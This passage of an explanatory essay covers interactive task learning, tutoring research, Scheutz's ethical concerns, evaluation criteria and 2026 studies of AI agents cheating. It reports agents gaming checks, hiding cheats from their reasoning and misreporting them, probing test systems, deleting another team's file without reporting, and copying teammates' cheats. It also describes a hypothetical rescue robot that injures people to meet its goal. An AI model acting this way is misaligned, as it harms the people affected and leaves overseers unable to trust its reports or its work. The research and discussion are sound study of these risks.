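- *Tutors diagnose misconceptions.* They often know which correct ideas a student lacks, but rarely which false ones the student holds. Telling them about the false ones does not usually make their teaching more effective.
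- *Tutors choose each task to fit the student.* They mostly follow a standard sequence from easy to difficult and adjust how fast they move through it.
- *Tutors use clever strategies*, such as leading a student to see that a wrong answer has absurd consequences. They can do this but seldom do.
- *Students steer the lesson with questions.* Medical students in one study asked about 3.3 nontrivial questions an hour.
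- *Praise helps students learn.* Its effects are complicated, and an analysis of hundreds of feedback interventions found a small negative effect on performance.

These findings weaken part of the case for ITL, which assumed that a teacher fits each remark to the learner's needs. Human tutors do this only roughly. They notice what is missing and supply it, but they don't usually work out why the student went wrong.

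### How well tutoring works

In 1984 the education researcher Benjamin Bloom claimed that human tutoring raised performance by two standard deviations, which would put the average tutored student above about 98% of untutored ones. VanLehn's 2011 review of experiments found a much smaller benefit. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* page gives the review's figures as 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors and 0.76 for "step-based" systems, which give feedback and hints on each step of a solution. Systems that respond to the final answer alone raised performance by 0.31.

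The review tested the belief, described in slides by VanLehn (2012), that more frequent interaction makes tutoring more effective. This seems to be true until the tutor is responding to every step, after which further interaction adds little. du Boulay (2015) adds that the comparison was with average human tutors, and that expert tutors did better than the machines. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching, but the gain depended heavily on whether evaluators used locally written or standardized tests.

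Those systems taught material their designers had prepared in advance. The reviews also predate LLM-based tutors, so the figures may not apply to those tutors.

VanLehn considers engagement arguably the most important factor in classroom learning, and tutors, especially human ones, keep students engaged. They can also judge how well a student has grasped each piece of knowledge and decide whether to explain it or let the student work it out. But novice tutors sometimes give so many prompts that students learn less, even though they make fewer errors.

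### What a machine can expect from its teacher

VanLehn also considered what happens when a person teaches a machine. People like to explain, and some believe that one clear explanation should be enough, so they may become frustrated when a robot still makes mistakes.

Tutors are much better at noticing errors. In one study, they followed up 95% of the errors that students did not immediately catch themselves. But another study found that tutors directly acknowledged an error only 24% of the time. They prefer to pause, hint or ask a question, which spares the student embarrassment and gives them a chance to correct the mistake. People may be just as polite to a robot, so it has to recognize that a hesitation can mean "wrong".

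The teacher probably won't find the cause of a learner's error. Human tutors tend to teach the correct method again, which is enough for most students. VanLehn suggests that a machine should debug itself by inventing test cases to work out what it has misunderstood.

A machine should also have a good answer to "Do you understand?" When researchers recorded students' comments on their own understanding, 85% of poor learners' comments were positive, compared with 54% of good learners' comments. The good learners' doubts were also more specific. One wondered whether a physics problem should include acceleration due to gravity, whereas a poor learner might ask only what to do next. A similarly specific question from the window-cleaning robot would be whether the teacher cared about the wiping movement or about where the cloth ended up.

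## How to check what a taught machine has learned

A lesson can go smoothly and still leave the learner with a dangerous idea of the task. Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* (chapter 18), imagines a robot that searches collapsed buildings after a disaster and reports the wounded people it finds. When it finds someone unhurt, it injures them so that it can report them, because its instructions cover only wounded people.

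This can happen without malice or any fault in the robot's planning. A planner looks for actions that make the next step possible, as Rosie does when it opens the pantry for the plate. For the rescue robot, "this person is wounded" is another condition to bring about. A human rescuer would know that the aim is to help people and that the wounds only indicate who needs help most. Scheutz admits that the case sounds "comically bizarre" but argues that such behavior is hard to prevent without telling the machine which actions it must not take.

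In Scheutz's more everyday examples, someone who tells a robot to build a fence assumes that it won't dismantle the neighbor's fence for the wood, and someone who asks for a Thanksgiving turkey dinner assumes that the turkey will be dead before the cooking starts. People leave these assumptions unstated because they expect each other to act as what the law calls a "reasonable person".

### Who teaches the norms, and who takes the blame

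The unspoken rules cover manners as well as law and morals. A robot carrying a knife should not move toward people with the blade pointing at them. If it needs the screwdriver in its teacher's hand, it should ask for it. Some rules, such as how direct a polite request can be, vary between cultures.

Scheutz thought ITL had an advantage here because a teacher can state the rules along with the task, whereas a dataset usually doesn't include them. LLMs have weakened that contrast because they learn from text that contains a great deal about property, manners and cooking, so few of them would need a warning about the live turkey.

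Leaving the rules to the teacher also has drawbacks. Some teachers won't care about ethics or won't be able to explain it, and a few may want to train a machine for terrorism. Members of a family may want to teach the same robot different things. A learner like Rosie, which assumes that every instruction is correct, has no protection against these problems. Scheutz calls blind obedience "a recipe for disaster" and wants safeguards built into the machine's basic design. But he had not yet found good answers to the questions of who may teach a robot, whose orders it should follow and who is responsible for what it does.

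Blame is harder to assign in ITL than in other machine learning. If a dataset lacks some information, nobody can fault the algorithm for failing to learn it. When a lesson fails in ITL, the machine may have missed something it should have inferred, or the teacher may have left out something essential. The teacher can't easily know how much the machine already understands, and a humanlike voice or body encourages people to assume it understands more than it does. A designer who makes a robot seem more human than it is may therefore cause the teacher to leave something out, and others may then blame the teacher.

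Teaching could affect the teacher in other ways. Scheutz suggests that people may feel guilty when their robot fails, or proud when it succeeds, and become attached to a machine that feels nothing in return. They may also feel what the philosopher Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", a sense of inadequacy at seeing our own products surpass us. For example, a teacher might start to explain a drill, and the robot might say that it has just learned everything it needs from other robots. Scheutz cites a 2015 study by Williams and others as evidence that people find such covert communication between robots eerie. The other effects are plausible, but Scheutz offers them mainly as questions for research.

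In one of the book's examples, a robot learns to assemble a chest of drawers from a manual, then finds shortcuts and uses several grippers at once. Halfway through, the teacher sees that the robot has departed from the manual but can't tell whether it has improved the method or misunderstood it.

If machines can share what they learn, teaching one could teach every machine connected to it. Scheutz calls the effect on jobs and the economy "anybody's guess". Mistakes would spread the same way, so one misunderstanding about wounded people could reach a whole fleet of rescue robots. Scheutz also asks how people could switch off a taught machine that becomes dangerous, a question that applies equally to other learning machines.

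### Can the teacher see what the machine has learned?

According to Gluck and Laird, even experts understand learning machines poorly. Developers often need a long technical investigation to find out what a system has learned, and a teacher can't wait for one during a lesson.

The editors traced these difficulties to the lack of scientific agreement about what understanding is or how to assess it. People usually assume that others understand them and seldom check rigorously. Calling the lack of agreement the root cause seems too strong, since LLMs now handle language far better than the systems of 2019 did, without anyone first settling the definition. A teacher can also test what a machine does in a new situation without a theory of understanding.

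In natural interaction, people use conversation and demonstration to expose misunderstandings. Salvucci and colleagues consider an alternative they call radical transparency, in which trainers can see a machine's internal workings in an easily understood form. Trainers could program the machine with diagrams, browse what it knows about the world and its tasks, and follow a summary of its current state. The machine would not need humanlike communication skills. Salvucci and colleagues doubt that anyone could summarize a complex agent's thinking well enough to make learning to work with it no harder than learning to work with a dog or a horse, but they think the idea might suit simpler agents.

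Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people a partial view of this kind. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how well that reasoning reveals cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

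Scheutz wondered whether a machine could prove it had learned a task by restating it in its own words. AISI's findings give some reason for caution. When AISI asked models about their own conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. This evidence is indirect, because AISI asked about past actions rather than the content of a lesson. Still, a teacher would be wise to watch the machine do the task as well as listen to its account.

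### Measuring a learner

Salvucci and colleagues propose criteria for judging the interaction, the tasks and the learning. The criteria for tasks include how varied, unpredictable and dangerous they are. The criteria most specific to a taught machine concern the interaction and the learning, and several of them suggest fairly simple experiments.

| Criterion | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Speed | Measure the time, examples or rounds of practice that the learner needs to perform adequately. |
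| Transfer | Teach wiping a table, then wiping a window, and see whether the window takes fewer instructions or trials than it otherwise would. |
| Interference | Teach a new task, then count the errors it causes in an old one and measure how much teaching it takes to correct them. |
| Robustness to poor teachers | Delete more and more words from the instructions, or provide fewer and less varied examples. |
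| Safety with a malicious teacher | Mix acceptable lessons with harmful or false ones and see whether the learner can tell them apart. |

Transfer and interference have to be measured together, because a learner that generalizes readily will pick up similar tasks quickly but may also confuse them. Kirk's experiments with Rosie tested transfer and one kind of interference. They did not test robustness to a poor teacher, because the lessons came from a script.

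Salvucci and colleagues also suggest ways to test the interaction. Experimenters could forbid the teacher to speak or gesture and measure how much worse the learner performs. They could compare the machine's regular teacher with a newcomer to find out whether the machine has adapted to the regular one. To test whether ITL helps people who can't program, they could compare the time a professional programmer takes to build a behavior with the time an untrained person takes to learn how to teach the machine and then teach it the same behavior.

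None of these proposals fully covers the case of the rescue robot. One proposed measure of performance is the percentage of the goal that the agent completes, and a robot that injures people in order to report them could score very well on it. The safety test concerns a malicious or mischievous teacher, but the rescue robot's teacher meant well. Salvucci and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem when they say that a learner should cope with an incomplete description. But to test for a missing rule, the experimenter has to think of the rule that the teacher forgot.

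LLMs add a difficulty that the book's contributors didn't face. A model may have read about a task long before the lesson, so a quick success doesn't show that it learned anything from the teacher. A fair test of speed or transfer needs a task the model has never encountered, such as a game invented for the purpose.

### Standard tasks and challenge problems

Salvucci and colleagues did not want to turn their criteria into fixed benchmarks yet. ITL was a young field, and they thought researchers should first be free to explore different tasks, kinds of interaction and learning mechanisms. They also warned that designers could add task-specific tricks to raise an agent's score on a particular measure, so they wanted to apply the criteria across a diverse set of tasks.

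They nevertheless saw value in a small set of standard tasks, mainly for research on people. Psychologists rarely study how people learn whole tasks through interaction because too much happens at once to control. A simple card game, with instructions in restricted English and fixed examples of legal and illegal moves, would make the experiment manageable. Researchers could also teach the game to both Rosie and a person in a brain scanner, then compare Rosie's internal states with the person's brain activity to look for parts of the brain that do similar work.

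Wray and colleagues were keener on shared goals and recommended "challenge problems" in each of the Forum's five target domains: assistive robotics, healthcare, education, training and gaming. The problems had to be solvable within two to five years but hard enough to take researchers beyond simplified laboratory tasks. Groups working on the same problem could compare and share their results.

Wray and colleagues worried that researchers would focus on games and neglect the other four domains. Games are cheap and many are free, while the other domains usually require robots or human participants. Games could show the advantage of ITL, since systems that learned them without a teacher often needed millions of trials. But methods that work only in games would be of little use to a hospital. Wray and colleagues therefore looked for problems in the other domains that researchers could start on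 with robot simulators and public data.

Their example of an easy starting point was a trainable "pet" on a phone or tablet. Its owner could use text, speech, drawings or photos to teach it to answer simple questions or play games, and it would build on earlier lessons. In a primary school, children could each teach their pet a skill and then compete to see whose pet had learned it best.

LLM-based assistants on phones now accept all these kinds of input, and they can answer questions and play simple games without any lessons. They are more capable than the imagined pet but less suitable for the classroom competition, because the children can't find out who taught best if every pet already knows the material.

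### Agents that reach the goal in the wrong way

By 2026, researchers were measuring behavior much like the rescue robot's, which they call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. According to NIST, the US standards agency, reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking because a model may learn to use a loophole in a training task if doing so earns a high reward. A check that tests only whether a reported person is wounded would leave such a loophole.

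The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking among the best models is uncertain, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance cannot explain the gap between the best and worst models.

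In a case that resembles Scheutz's fence, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This freed up space, so the agent had succeeded by the narrowest reading of the task.

These results support Scheutz's worry that a machine can achieve the stated goal in a way its user would never accept. A lack of common sense explains them less well, because an LLM can usually say that deleting a colleague's file is wrong, and the models in AISI's tests sometimes recognized a possible cheat before going ahead with it. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of training largely explain why some models cheat more than others. If so, the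 choice of model may matter more than anything the teacher says about norms.

The teacher's words do have some effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested Scheutz's remedy of explicit prohibitions on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The rate of cheating was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with strict instructions that listed forbidden behaviors and said cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from looking up answers online toward probing the test system. A prohibition can block one way of cheating and leave the agent to find another, and nobody can list every way in advance. Efroni's benchmark is designed partly to test whether a prompt can prevent cheats that its writer did not anticipate.

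The tests also differ from ITL in that the agents received their instructions at the start and then worked alone, whereas a teacher could watch the first few attempts and step in. The rates are therefore more informative about what happens once the teacher has left, and they don't show how often a machine would misbehave after a proper lesson.

Such behavior also occurs outside tests. The evaluation group METR has collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and some deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 public reports from users. An AI classifier labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about an agent that misbehaved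 than one that did its job, so they can't show how common such behavior is. But they suggest that users complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that cheat to pass a check.

Scheutz's idea was that one lesson could reach many machines, but cheating can spread among them too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see records of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record to copy from, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

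Scheutz had imagined machines passing on a task that a person had deliberately taught one of them, but Vaid's agents picked up cheating, which nobody had set out to teach. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A teacher with several connected machines may need to correct more than the one that made the mistake, because the others may already have copied it.
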